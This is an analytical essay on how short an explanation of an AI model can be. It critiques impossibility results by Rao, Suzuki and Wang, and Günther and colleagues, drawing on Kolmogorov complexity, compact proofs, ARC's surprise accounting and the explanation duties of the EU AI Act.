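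Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, found the estimate reasonable but doubted that it mattered so much, because AIs could do most of the work and the accuracy someone needs depends on the purpose. He suggested that auditing a model for deception might only require recognising when the circuits responsible are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. An interpretability method that has to withstand further training might require explaining nearly all of it. If explanations grow in proportion, 0.0001% of 10 terabytes is 80 million bits, or 80 long novels, which one person could read in about six months. Greenblatt thought that using AIs was plausible and probably necessary, but maintained that a description can be sparse and short for its subject and still be huge in absolute terms.

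### Could a kilobyte be enough?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise the effort to reverse-engineer networks from their internal parts. They doubt that anyone could distil terabytes of weights into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, engineers could probably simplify the model itself and make it orders of magnitude more efficient, so nobody would have needed such a complex system.

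The inference is sound for storage. If the paragraph determines every output and a computer can execute it, then it is a program for f, and the owner could delete the weights.

A short program can be extremely slow. The rules of Go fit on a page, and with the added instruction "try every continuation to the end of the game and pick a move that guarantees the best result", that page describes a perfect player. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, put the number of possible games above 10^(10^48), and no computer could finish the search for the opening move. A trained network plays less than perfectly but answers almost at once. Its weights take up space partly because they save it from repeating a long computation, so someone with a one-page description of a player could still have a good reason to keep the large network.

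The inference also fails for most paragraphs that people would accept as explanations. A paragraph that is right on 95% of inputs cannot replace the model if customers pay for the other 5%. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves warn that compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. A paragraph may also rely on what its reader knows. "It looks for people about to step off the kerb" is short because the reader can recognise a person and a kerb. An engineer who wanted to replace the model with that sentence would also have to build something that recognises them.

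Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. His point seems to be better evidence than the argument from efficiency. Programmers had strong incentives to find such rules and spent decades looking. Their failure is weak evidence about K(f), which allows programs of any running time, but strong evidence about rules that people can discover and computers can run quickly. Those rules would make good explanations.

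### Short programs that nobody understands

Lillicrap and Kording describe a familiar case where people understand a short text but not what it produces. The code that defines and trains a network for image recognition or Go fills a few computer screens. Students learn it in a course and can adapt it to new problems. Yet the same people can inspect every weight of the trained network and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. For image recognition, the training images carry most of the information in the description. For a network that learns Go by playing itself, the code is nearly the whole description, but people who read it still cannot say how the trained network chooses its moves.

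Smaller networks do not solve the problem either. According to Lillicrap and Kording, engineers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions. At 16 bits each, 100,000 parameters take 1.6 million bits, so a network that people could not understand would still fit within a budget of two novels.

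Charles Bennett's logical depth helps explain the Go case. An object's depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from a description of nearly minimal length. More exactly, it is the running time of the fastest program that is at most s bits longer than the shortest, where s is a chosen tolerance. A coin-toss table is shallow because its shortest program mostly copies the table out. The table for "always no" is also shallow. A table of perfect Go moves is probably deep, because a program that stored it would be fast but far too long to qualify, and the known short programs have to search. In *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett prefers depth to entropy as a measure of the complexity that simple processes gradually build up.

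Bennett (1994) also distinguishes a system that is merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has already happened. Training code is the first kind of system and a trained network is the second. A person who understands the code knows how the computation starts and what each step does, but this helps very little in predicting the result after months on thousands of chips.

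This suggests that a human budget needs a limit on steps as well as bits. Someone who carried out one step a second for 80,000 working hours would complete 288 million steps, which an ordinary processor can do in under a second. A 300-bit program that runs for a minute on a laptop would therefore take too long for anyone to work through by hand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) objects that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity and so model people poorly.

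Even fast, short descriptions can be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count separately the bits that describe the network's parts and wiring and the bits that connect those parts to concepts the reader has. If a new description saves 10,000 bits on the parts but needs 12,000 more to connect them to the reader's concepts, it is a worse explanation.

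Concluding that a short description is understandable requires a further assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that reverse-engineering networks would be hopeless without it. The principle may hold for some networks but not others, and we can't tell which from the size of I_k.

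Conversely, an understandable explanation may not have to be short, although Lillicrap and Kording think it does, at least on present experience. They contrast Go with tic-tac-toe, where a player who follows three rules never loses, even though there are 255,168 possible games. In Go, however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still matter. But people use long texts that nobody holds in mind all at once, such as tax codes and the source code of operating systems, by looking up what they need. The limit seems to apply to how much someone must read to answer one question, and a manual of many volumes with a good index could stay within it.

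### What vocabulary can save

Shannon's twin could rebuild a passage from a few numbers only because the twin knew English. A general-purpose compressor has to learn the language from the text it is compressing, whereas a language model has learned it in advance. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) considers the second case more relevant to what people usually mean by the entropy of English. One bit per character is therefore the figure for a reader with the right background.

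The corresponding quantity for functions is the conditional complexity K(f | y), the length of the shortest program for f on a machine that also has y. Teaching a reader new concepts is like giving the machine a textbook on credit risk. It changes which functions fit in k bits, but not the maximum number that can fit.

There is also a limit on what background can save for one function. A program for y, followed by a program that computes f with the help of y, is itself a program for f. Apart from a small overhead,

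K(f) ≤ K(y) + K(f | y).

A reader's knowledge can therefore shorten a manual by at most as many bits as that knowledge contains. Suppose K(f) for the 10-terabyte model were the full 80 trillion bits. Shortening its exact manual to a hundredth of its length, as Greenblatt suggested human concepts might, would require a reader whose concepts held more than 79 trillion bits. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate by Mollica and Piantadosi that people store about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 million bits, when they learn a language. People know much besides language, but probably not 10 terabytes about the contents of one model. The hundredfold reduction is more believable if K(f) is far below the file size, or if the manual leaves out most of the details.

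Defining a new word shortens an explanation when the concept comes up often. Suppose a concept takes 300 bits to define and an explanation uses it 100 times. Spelling it out each time takes 30,000 bits. If the writer defines a word for it and that word makes up one in a thousand words, each use takes about 10 bits, and the total is about 1,300, including the definition. The new word takes a share of the available codes, which lengthens the codes for other words by only 0.0014 bits each, so a page that never uses the new word gets less than one bit longer.

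Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make the same case without the arithmetic. They grant that any machine concept may have a long description in ordinary words, but point out that someone without the word "house" would have to repeat its description every time and could not form "houseboat". As an example of people learning machine concepts, they cite Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title. Hewitt and colleagues stress that a new concept has to be just within the learner's reach, so the result may not carry over to weaker players.

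Teaching a new word to a model is easier to measure. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added words one at a time to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT. For each word, they trained only the list of numbers that represents it, using 2,100 examples of answers with some property, such as flattery or brevity. They then used the word to ask for such answers to 100 new questions. On average over seven properties, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

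The researchers also asked the model to explain each word in English. Replacing the word with its explanation closed 83% of the gap on average. In this model a word's representation has 2,560 numbers, about 41,000 bits at 16 bits each, so a passage of English with far fewer bits had most of the same effect. But for answers that use "like" very often, the new word closed 103% of the gap and its explanation only 32%.

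How much a short description conveys depends on who reads it. Gemma learned a new word from single-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never learned the new word. For these models, the four-letter word "lack" works as an instruction to be brief, but few people would guess that. A change that looks small to a person can also have a large effect on a model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing a single word with a recent near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation.

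### Which length should be short?

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, thinks debates about length and precision come too early. He compares himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla, who has no use for a list of every plate and cable and first needs to learn how a combustion engine works. Bushnaq would like a sketch of a program that can talk and that he could write himself, without training anything. Lillicrap and Kording set a similar standard for a useful description of a network. Greenblatt replied that such a sketch may not exist or may be disappointing.

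A researcher on a project about proofs replied that Bushnaq was measuring the wrong length. In this view, compressing the full record of the network's computation on all its data matters more than compressing the list of weights. That record is far longer. The weights of the model with 8 billion parameters take up 2.56 × 10^11 bits, while a single pass over its 7 terabytes of training text takes about 3 × 10^22 operations, assuming four characters per token and two operations per parameter for each token.

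The project is small enough to check in full. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. "Return the largest number" is therefore an excellent explanation in Rao's sense, and it takes about 25 characters. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove from the weights that a given network is accurate, which is harder.

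They first worked out how the networks operate. Each network gives larger numbers exponentially more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 per step, and copies the number that receives the most. The team then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. Each proof consists of a general argument and a computation on the particular weights. The computation is much longer than the argument, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

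| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking all triples of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter but loses 25 points, and without one algebraic trick its guarantee drops to 34.9%. At a given length, proofs that treat attention as depending on a single pattern gave better guarantees for networks where that pattern was more dominant, so a more accurate account of the mechanism produced a better proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity.

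The difficulty is that simplifying a matrix leaves a small error, and a proof has to allow for errors in different matrices combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. This is a serious obstacle for larger networks, where errors can build up in many more places.

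### Explanations for algorithms to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, considers proofs about large networks unworkable for this reason. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that errors are unrelated until someone points out a pattern, then revising the estimate. It scores an explanation by adding the bits of coincidence in the explanation itself to the bits of surprise that remain afterwards.

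Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this takes 1 bit and reduces the total surprise from 256 bits to 106.25. A longer explanation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise. "Always true" is a shorter description of the function, but the 23-bit explanation also shows why this circuit computes it.

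ARC does not expect people to read such explanations for real networks. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as long as the network, up to a constant factor, and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm uses it to estimate something people care about, such as how often the model would produce a catastrophic output. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with probability one in a million. Random testing would need about 10^18 trials to see one. An algorithm given the three events and the fact that they are independent could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million trials in total, and multiply the results.

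A budget this large has room for the weights themselves, so the counting bound is no obstacle. The human reader receives only the estimate. Giving a probability between 1 and 10^(−18) to the nearest power of two takes about 6 bits. People would still have to trust the algorithm. An explanation could also simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires estimates that are good on average across randomly chosen questions about the same network. It also hopes to find the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. By late 2025 ARC had algorithms that match random sampling on some idealised problems, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix.

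## Check a published impossibility claim

Three recent papers claim to prove that complex AI models cannot have certain kinds of explanation. Their definitions of a good explanation differ so much that an explanation could pass one paper's test and fail another's. All three also draw conclusions about regulation, so it matters which premises their proofs use and whether any law requires the kinds of explanation they rule out.

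### Rao's trilemma

Rao's Theorem 4.6 states that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error at the same time. The proof has four premises:

- People can interpret an explanation g only if K(g) is at most some fixed number, k_human.
- With unrestricted capabilities, K(f) can be arbitrarily large.
- The error is the largest gap between the outputs of f and g on any input.
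- Errors below some threshold are negligible.

If K(f) exceeds k_human, every explanation within the budget differs from f on at least one input, by the same reasoning as in the Complexity Gap Theorem. Rao then asserts that the error becomes non-negligible as K(f) rises further above k_human, citing Theorem 2.18. But that theorem's lower bound, the smallest distance between a correct output and any other output, does not depend on K(f).

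A model can be far too complex for the budget and still be almost identical to a simple rule. Suppose a lender's model has 60 yes/no inputs and follows a short rule, except that it gives the opposite answer on one in a billion of the possible applications, chosen at random. There are 2^60 possible applications, so there are about 1.15 billion exceptions. For almost any choice of exceptions, K(f) is about 36 billion bits, more than five times what someone could read in forty years of full-time work. Yet if the lender received ten million applications a year, spread evenly over the possible ones, the rule would fail about once a century. With ten more inputs and the same share of exceptions, K(f) would be about a thousand times larger, but the rule's error rate would be the same.

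The largest gap is 1 here, as it is for any yes/no explanation with even one mistake. But for models that return a number, Rao's step fails even by this measure. Suppose a simple scorecard gives a probability of default to six decimal places, and f is the model we get by tossing a coin for every possible application and adding 0.000001 to the scorecard's output whenever it lands heads. With 60 inputs, K(f) is around 10^18 bits, but the scorecard never differs from f by more than a millionth.

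Rao's Theorem 3.18 gives another bound, which does grow with the model's complexity. The error is at least a constant times C(f)^α / C(g)^β, where C is a practical measure of size, such as the number of nodes in a tree, and α and β are positive. This cannot hold for yes/no models in general, because their error never exceeds 1 while C(f)^α has no upper limit. The proof has a sign error in an exponent. It assumes that the smallest distance between outputs shrinks in proportion to C(f)^(−γ), but then uses C(f)^γ, which grows.

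A weaker version of the trilemma is true. A framework that permits every function also permits twenty-input truth tables filled in by coin tosses. Almost none of these has a short and accurate explanation, so the framework can't guarantee one for everything it permits. But these tables do nothing useful, and to extend the result to useful models, Rao would need to show that greater capability requires greater complexity. The proof assumes only that K(f) can be large.

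Rao's Remark 4.1 is sounder. A regulation that requires an explanation of at most k bits with error at most δ is infeasible for any model f whose shortest explanation of that accuracy has length κ_f(δ) greater than k. Rao advises regulators to assess feasibility before they apply such a requirement. In practice, feasibility is easier to show than infeasibility, because a developer can produce an explanation that meets the requirement, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

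Rao sees three ways out of the trilemma: limit the complexity of models, tolerate some explanation error, or give up on explanations that people can interpret. Tolerating error gives up very little if the error is one in a billion.

### What Article 13 requires

Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU AI Act may contradict itself. The article requires that deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Rao reads this as requiring that systems be explained and also stay accurate, and objects that a much simpler explanation of a complex model "must incur substantial error".

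This confuses two kinds of accuracy. A credit model is accurate if it predicts defaults well, while an explanation is accurate in Rao's sense if it reproduces the model's outputs. A bank that attaches a rough explanation to its model does not change the model's predictions. The two requirements would conflict only if the bank had to replace the model with the explanation.

Article 13 also does not demand an exact account of the whole model. The duty concerns the outputs that a deployer receives, and it sets no maximum length or error for an explanation, so it specifies no pair of k and δ that could be infeasible. A loan officer may be able to interpret and use a score of 0.31, even if she could not work out the next applicant's score, as long as she knows that it estimates the probability of default within a year, how reliable such estimates have been, and for which applicants they tend to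 be wrong.

Rao makes a similar argument about guidance on credit models from the US Federal Reserve and the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Rao's reason is that accurate explanations of high-dimensional data need exponentially many bits, but this claim relies on Theorem 3.2, which is only an upper bound.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

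According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Providers who follow these standards will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding obligations. If a standard limited both the length and the error of explanations, Rao's feasibility condition would be relevant.

### Suzuki and Wang's quadrilemma

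In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Atsushi Suzuki and Jing Wang consider only explanations that leave nothing out. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex. On average, only a long program can produce the correct output, even on a machine that already has the input.
- The AI performs well, which means that it gives correct outputs a high probability.
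- The explanation is short. Suzuki and Wang treat this as necessary for people to interpret it.
- The explanation is completely faithful. A fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision.

The last condition requires more than identifying the AI. A serial number would identify it, but nobody could calculate probabilities from the number alone.

To state the result, let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives output y for input x. The perplexity of y is 1/Q(y|x), and its logarithm is the number of bits of surprise when y turns out to be correct. Let ℓ be the length in bits of the explanation for input x, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Averaged over inputs and their correct outputs,

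E[log2(1/Q(y|x))] + E[ℓ + 2 log2(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(y|x)] + c.

The constant c depends on the machine and on the program that interprets explanations, but not on the AI or the environment.

The proof uses a two-part code, like the argument about networks that memorise coin tosses. Given x, the explanation provides the probability of every output. These probabilities can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that each output has an interval as wide as its probability. A binary fraction of at most log2(1/Q(y|x)) + 4 digits is then enough to identify y's interval. The explanation and the fraction together describe y given x, so their combined length cannot be less than C(y|x), apart from overheads. The extra logarithm is the length needed to mark where the explanation stops.

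#### A numerical case

Suppose correct answers to users' questions have 1,000 characters, and the shortest program that produces an answer from its question averages 3,000 bits. An AI predicts these answers at one bit per character, so its expected log-perplexity is 1,000 bits. If we ignore c, completely faithful explanations must average at least about 1,980 bits. A better AI, with a log-perplexity of 500 bits, raises the minimum to about 2,480. In 7-bit ASCII, these minimums are about 280 and 350 characters.

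The lower bound cannot rise much further, because a program can always quote the answer, so C(y|x) is at most 7,000 bits plus a constant. Even for a perfect AI, this inequality doesn't require a longer explanation than that. Anyone who can read the answer can read an explanation of the same length. If the AI always gives the same answer to a question, "it gives this answer with probability 1", followed by the answer, is a completely faithful explanation for that input.

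The ceiling rises with the length of the output. Suzuki and Wang note that their result also covers explanations of a network's internal workings if we add its internal states to the output. For a network with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, at 16 bits each, this adds about 2 million bits per token.

The floor also depends on what makes the outputs complex. It would be near zero if log-perplexity were about as large as C(y|x). Suzuki and Wang address this possibility with an environment in which the correct output is always the same patternless string. A good AI can then have zero log-perplexity, however complex the string is. This shows that the floor can be high, but not that it is high for ordinary language. When many wordings of an email are equally good, the choice among them adds to both the log-perplexity and the complexity, so it contributes little to the floor.

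#### Pooling many prompts

The inequality also applies to an explanation of the whole AI, but the lower bound it gives is only about the length of one answer. Treating many prompts as a single input can raise that bound enormously. Suppose an AI has perfectly memorised a directory of a million people with random ten-digit phone numbers. Each number takes about 33 bits, so the bound for a single name is at most 33 bits. If the input is the list of all the names and the output is the list of all their numbers, the output almost certainly has a complexity of about 33 million bits. The AI's log-perplexity is zero, so an explanation of the whole AI needs about that many bits, as much as 33 long novels. Combining the prompts makes no difference if each name has a separate explanation, because the lengths of those explanations add up too.

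Suzuki and Wang count the history of prompts in a chat as one input, but they do not pool separate conversations. Pooling them would not settle the matter for a chat model, because a million answers share grammar, vocabulary and facts, so their joint complexity may be far below a million times the complexity of one. The floor also cannot exceed the AI's own Kolmogorov complexity by more than a small overhead, because the AI's shortest program is itself a completely faithful explanation. We therefore still need a lower bound on the complexity of one trained model.

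#### Why they measure outputs

We could instead measure the environment by the complexity of P, the probability distribution of correct outputs for each input. An AI whose explanation is shorter than the complexity of P by more than a constant cannot match P exactly, so its log-perplexity is above the minimum. But Suzuki and Wang prove in Proposition 9 that the excess can be arbitrarily small, however large the difference in length.

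The construction starts with a simple distribution over all strings and moves a small amount of probability from the first string to a patternless string of, for example, a million bits. Anyone with a program for the new distribution could find the patternless string by comparing the two distributions string by string, so the program needs nearly a million bits. An AI that uses the original distribution has a very short explanation, and it performs almost perfectly if the amount of probability moved is small enough.

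Rao's trilemma has the same weakness. Suzuki and Wang avoid it by averaging the complexity of the outputs the environment produces, so a patternless string that almost never occurs barely affects the average.

#### How they apply the bound

Suzuki and Wang conclude that most applications of large models should give up complete faithfulness and that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. They do not calculate the floor for any application and consider doing so practically impossible. They hypothesize that language is complex enough, and support this by pointing out that text generation did not work well until large language models arrived.

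In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang argue that people cannot read through all of a large model's weights, but the single-prompt inequality does not rule out a much shorter faithful explanation. Their theorem also places no limit on a rule that is right 95% of the time, because they leave explanations with some error to future work.

### How much an explanation rules out

A completely faithful explanation may tell its reader nothing new, as when it repeats the AI's answer. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. It covers explanations computed after training for individual outputs.

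The reader starts with a class F of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Once the reader learns the model's output for one input, x0, only the functions in F that give the same output at x0 remain. The explanation then rules out any of these that would have received a different explanation at x0. An explanation that only repeats the output rules out no further functions.

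Counting limits how many functions short explanations can rule out. Of the functions with twenty yes/no inputs, 2^1,048,575 agree with the model at x0. There are fewer than 2^301 explanations of 300 bits or less, so at least one of them must leave 2^1,048,274 candidates or more. Günther and colleagues measure the flexibility of the remaining functions instead of their number. They call an explanation informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each of n randomly drawn inputs is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. A function's score is its average of label times output, and the Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest score in the class. For outputs between −1 and 1, it is 1 if the class can fit any labels and 0 if only one function remains.

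For the hallway lamp, write −1 for off and +1 for on, let F contain all 256 functions, and set n to 1. Suppose we know the lamp's state in one setting. The chance of drawing that setting is 1 in 8, and the score then averages zero. Otherwise the score is 1, so the complexity is 7/8. An explanation that reveals the state in a second setting lowers the complexity to 6/8, so it is informative. With continuous inputs such as income, the chance of drawing exactly the revealed input is zero, so revealing it lowers the complexity only if the functions in F are limited in some way, for example if they cannot change quickly near that input.

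This difference explains most of the results, which concern continuous inputs.

| Method | What the reader receives | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with each feature at x0 | Any differentiable function | Slopes have a limit and cannot change too fast |
| Counterfactual | Another input that gets the opposite decision | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | Trees have a maximum depth, or no closer input gets the opposite decision |
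| SHAP | Each feature's share of the gap between this output and the average output | A tree of any depth | Trees have a maximum depth |
| Anchor | A rule that x0 satisfies, and the share of inputs under the rule with the same decision | A tree of any depth, if the share is below 100% | Trees have a maximum depth, or the share is 100% |

The results for trees with a maximum depth hold when n is large enough. A differentiable function can bend sharply in a tiny region around x0, so it can have any slope at x0 and still fit random labels elsewhere. Gradients are uninformative even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, as long as small, steep wiggles are allowed. SHAP has the same problem with deep trees, even though it draws on the model's behaviour across much of the input space. Its values add up to the difference between the model's output at x0 and its average output, so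 they reveal the average, but a deep tree can fit random labels in very small leaves that hardly affect that average.

Developers could make explanations informative by guaranteeing something about the model, such as a limit on its curvature. Such a model can still perform well, since Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature. Developers could instead guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a certain distance of x0. Gradients with this guarantee are informative for all differentiable functions with a limit on their slopes. The nearest counterfactual and the anchor with a share of 100% are exceptions to the paper's title. They are informative even for very large classes of functions, because they determine the model's decision throughout a region. However, practical counterfactual methods usually search for a nearby input without guaranteeing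 that it is the nearest.

The test can reject useful explanations. Suppose an anchor covers a tenth of a bank's applicants, and 99.9% of them get the same decision. Someone who knows this can predict the decision for a random applicant covered by the anchor with 99.9% accuracy, whatever kind of function the model is. Yet if the model can be a tree of any depth, the anchor counts as uninformative, because the trees consistent with it can still fit any finite set of random labels. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from such explanations. The test can also accept nearly useless explanations, because any reduction in complexity counts. With twenty yes/no inputs and all functions allowed, revealing one more row of the truth table counts as informative, although more than a million rows remain unknown. Günther and colleagues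 say the next step is to measure the amount of information.

Günther and colleagues also consider the objection that an explanation should give the reason for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that it is hard or even impossible to judge an explanation method formally if each explanation is considered on its own. Practical methods probe the model at other inputs, so their explanations restrict what it can do there. This is a good reason to test methods by how much their explanations restrict the model, but a loan applicant may not need to know about the rest of the model. If a counterfactual correctly tells her that the bank would have approved a smaller loan, she can apply for that loan, even if the explanation is uninformative by this measure.

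Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people affected by AI decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that current methods of this kind could be appropriate under the Act without additional information. That conclusion depends on whether the law requires an explanation to show how the model treats other cases, and they acknowledge that the law's interpretation is still debated.

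The papers also differ on what makes a function simple. Parity on twenty inputs has a very short program, so it is simple by Rao's measure and can serve as its own explanation. But a tree needs twenty levels of questions to compute it, and an anchor with a share of 100% has to fix all twenty inputs, so it covers only one of about a million combinations of input values.

| Paper | What it counts | What faithfulness means | What it proves |
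|---|---|---|---|
| Rao | Bits in the shortest programs for f and g | A small largest gap between f and g | If K(g) is below K(f), g differs from f on at least one input |
| *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* | Bits in the explanation plus bits of surprise in correct outputs | A fixed program can calculate every output's probability from the explanation | Up to logarithmic terms, the total is at least the expected complexity of an output given its input |
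| Günther and colleagues | How well the remaining functions can fit random labels | No separate requirement, but the explanation must lower this measure | Four common methods fail for some large classes and succeed for restricted ones or with guarantees about a region |

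## Explain less than the whole model

The counting bound applies to short explanations that reproduce a whole function, exactly or approximately. Many people want an explanation of only part of it. A bank may care only about applications that someone could actually submit, a refused applicant only about applications similar to hers, and an auditor only about one kind of behaviour. Each restriction reduces the number of bits needed, but some reduce it far more than others.

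### Only the inputs that occur

Suppose a loan form has five multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the bank's software stores each option as a yes/no feature. The model then has twenty features and a truth table of 1,048,576 rows. Applicants who pick one option per question can produce only 4^5 = 1,024 of those rows. If nobody submits anything else, an explanation that is right on these rows has an expected error of zero, even if it is wrong on all the others. Such an explanation can be written in at most 1,024 bits, one per row, plus a short routine for finding the right row.

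Now suppose the model approves real applicants exactly when they tick the top income bracket, and its answers on the other 1,047,552 rows were set by coin tosses. K(f) is then almost certainly about a million bits, but the rule "approve if the top bracket is ticked" takes a few hundred bits at most and matches the model on every real application.

Under Rao's Lemma 2.15, every explanation shorter than K(f) has a positive error. This model is a counterexample, as is the model that computed parity on every input in use. The proof assumes that a simpler function and a list of corrections for the unused rows would together describe f in fewer than K(f) bits, but here the corrections alone take about a million bits.

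Rao uses this lemma to prove Theorem 2.16, that a perfect explanation has length exactly K(f). The theorem is correct if error means the largest gap on any input. For expected error, the length is the complexity of the simplest function that agrees with f on every input that occurs.

The counting bound still applies to the remaining 1,024 rows. If the model's answers on all these rows came from coin tosses, a 300-bit explanation would almost always be wrong on at least 19% of them, compared with 48.9% for the full table.

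The short explanation may also fail to predict the model's answer if the inputs change, for example if someone sends the bank's server a form with two income brackets ticked. The bank can prevent this by rejecting such forms automatically, which makes the explanation exact for every form that reaches the model.

#### Data of low dimension

For numerical inputs, Rao uses the box-counting dimension to measure how much of the input space the data occupy. Cover the data with boxes of side ε. If the number of boxes grows like ε^(−b) as ε shrinks, the dimension is b. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a flat sheet has dimension 2, even in a space of a thousand features. According to Theorem 3.17, an explanation with expected error δ needs only

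O((1/δ)^b log(1/δ))

bits. The exponent is the dimension of the data instead of the number of features. Rao's example is data with 1,000 features that lie close to a surface of dimension 10.

The theorem should require f to be Lipschitz. Rao assumes this on the grounds that a Lipschitz function can approximate any other f with negligible error, but that approximation may have to become steeper as δ shrinks, which would change the rate. The theorem should also require the data to lie exactly on the surface. Independent noise in every feature would give the data the full dimension of 1,000, although they would still resemble a surface at tolerances coarser than the noise.

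Even with these repairs, the explanation can be far too long for a person. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the construction in Rao's proof uses roughly 10^28 boxes for a surface of dimension 10, compared with 10^2,801 for the whole space. A better construction would need fewer boxes, but if error means the largest gap, the bump functions show that some functions on such a surface need 10^10 bits for an error just below 0.05. On a surface of dimension b, some functions need 10^b bits, so 300 bits can be enough for every such function only if the data have dimension 1 or 2.

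### One neighbourhood

A local explanation has to match the model only near an input x0. Rao defines its error as the largest gap between f and g within a neighbourhood of x0. By Lemma 3.14, the best local error for a given budget, averaged over all x0, is no larger than the best global error. This is because an explanation that stays within δ of f everywhere also does so in each neighbourhood. If the global error is also a largest gap, the inequality therefore holds for every x0, not only on average.

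Theorem 3.15 makes the much stronger claim that, for an L-Lipschitz function and a ball of any radius r around x0, a local explanation with error δ needs only O(log(Lr/δ)) bits.

For small balls the idea is sound. If r is at most δ/L, the output cannot change by more than δ within the ball, so the constant f(x0) is a good enough explanation. Storing that constant takes about 5 bits if outputs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.05. (The formula gives zero bits when r = δ/L, so it needs an extra term for the constant.)

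For larger balls, Rao divides the neighbourhood into about (Lr/δ)^d smaller balls, where d is the number of inputs. The program finds the small ball that contains the input and returns "the appropriate constant approximation". Rao counts the bits for r, δ and L, but not for the constants. The program must contain the constants or a method for calculating them, and for most functions no short method exists.

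This breaks the theorem when the ball is large enough to contain the whole input space. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.6 around the centre is enough. Every 1-Lipschitz function would then have a global explanation of O(log(1.6/δ)) bits, and halving δ would add only a fixed number of bits. But the bump functions need about a thousand times as many bits each time δ halves, so the bound fails whatever its constant.

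When the number of inputs is fixed and the balls are larger than δ/L, the correct bound is of order (Lr/δ)^d bits, plus the bits for the value at the centre. The table applies the bump construction to cube-shaped neighbourhoods, with ten inputs, L = 1 and an error just below 0.05.

| Side of the cube | Share of the input space | Bits that some function needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
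| 0.2 | 1 in 10 million | 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 170,000 | 59,049 |
| 1 | All of it | 10 billion |

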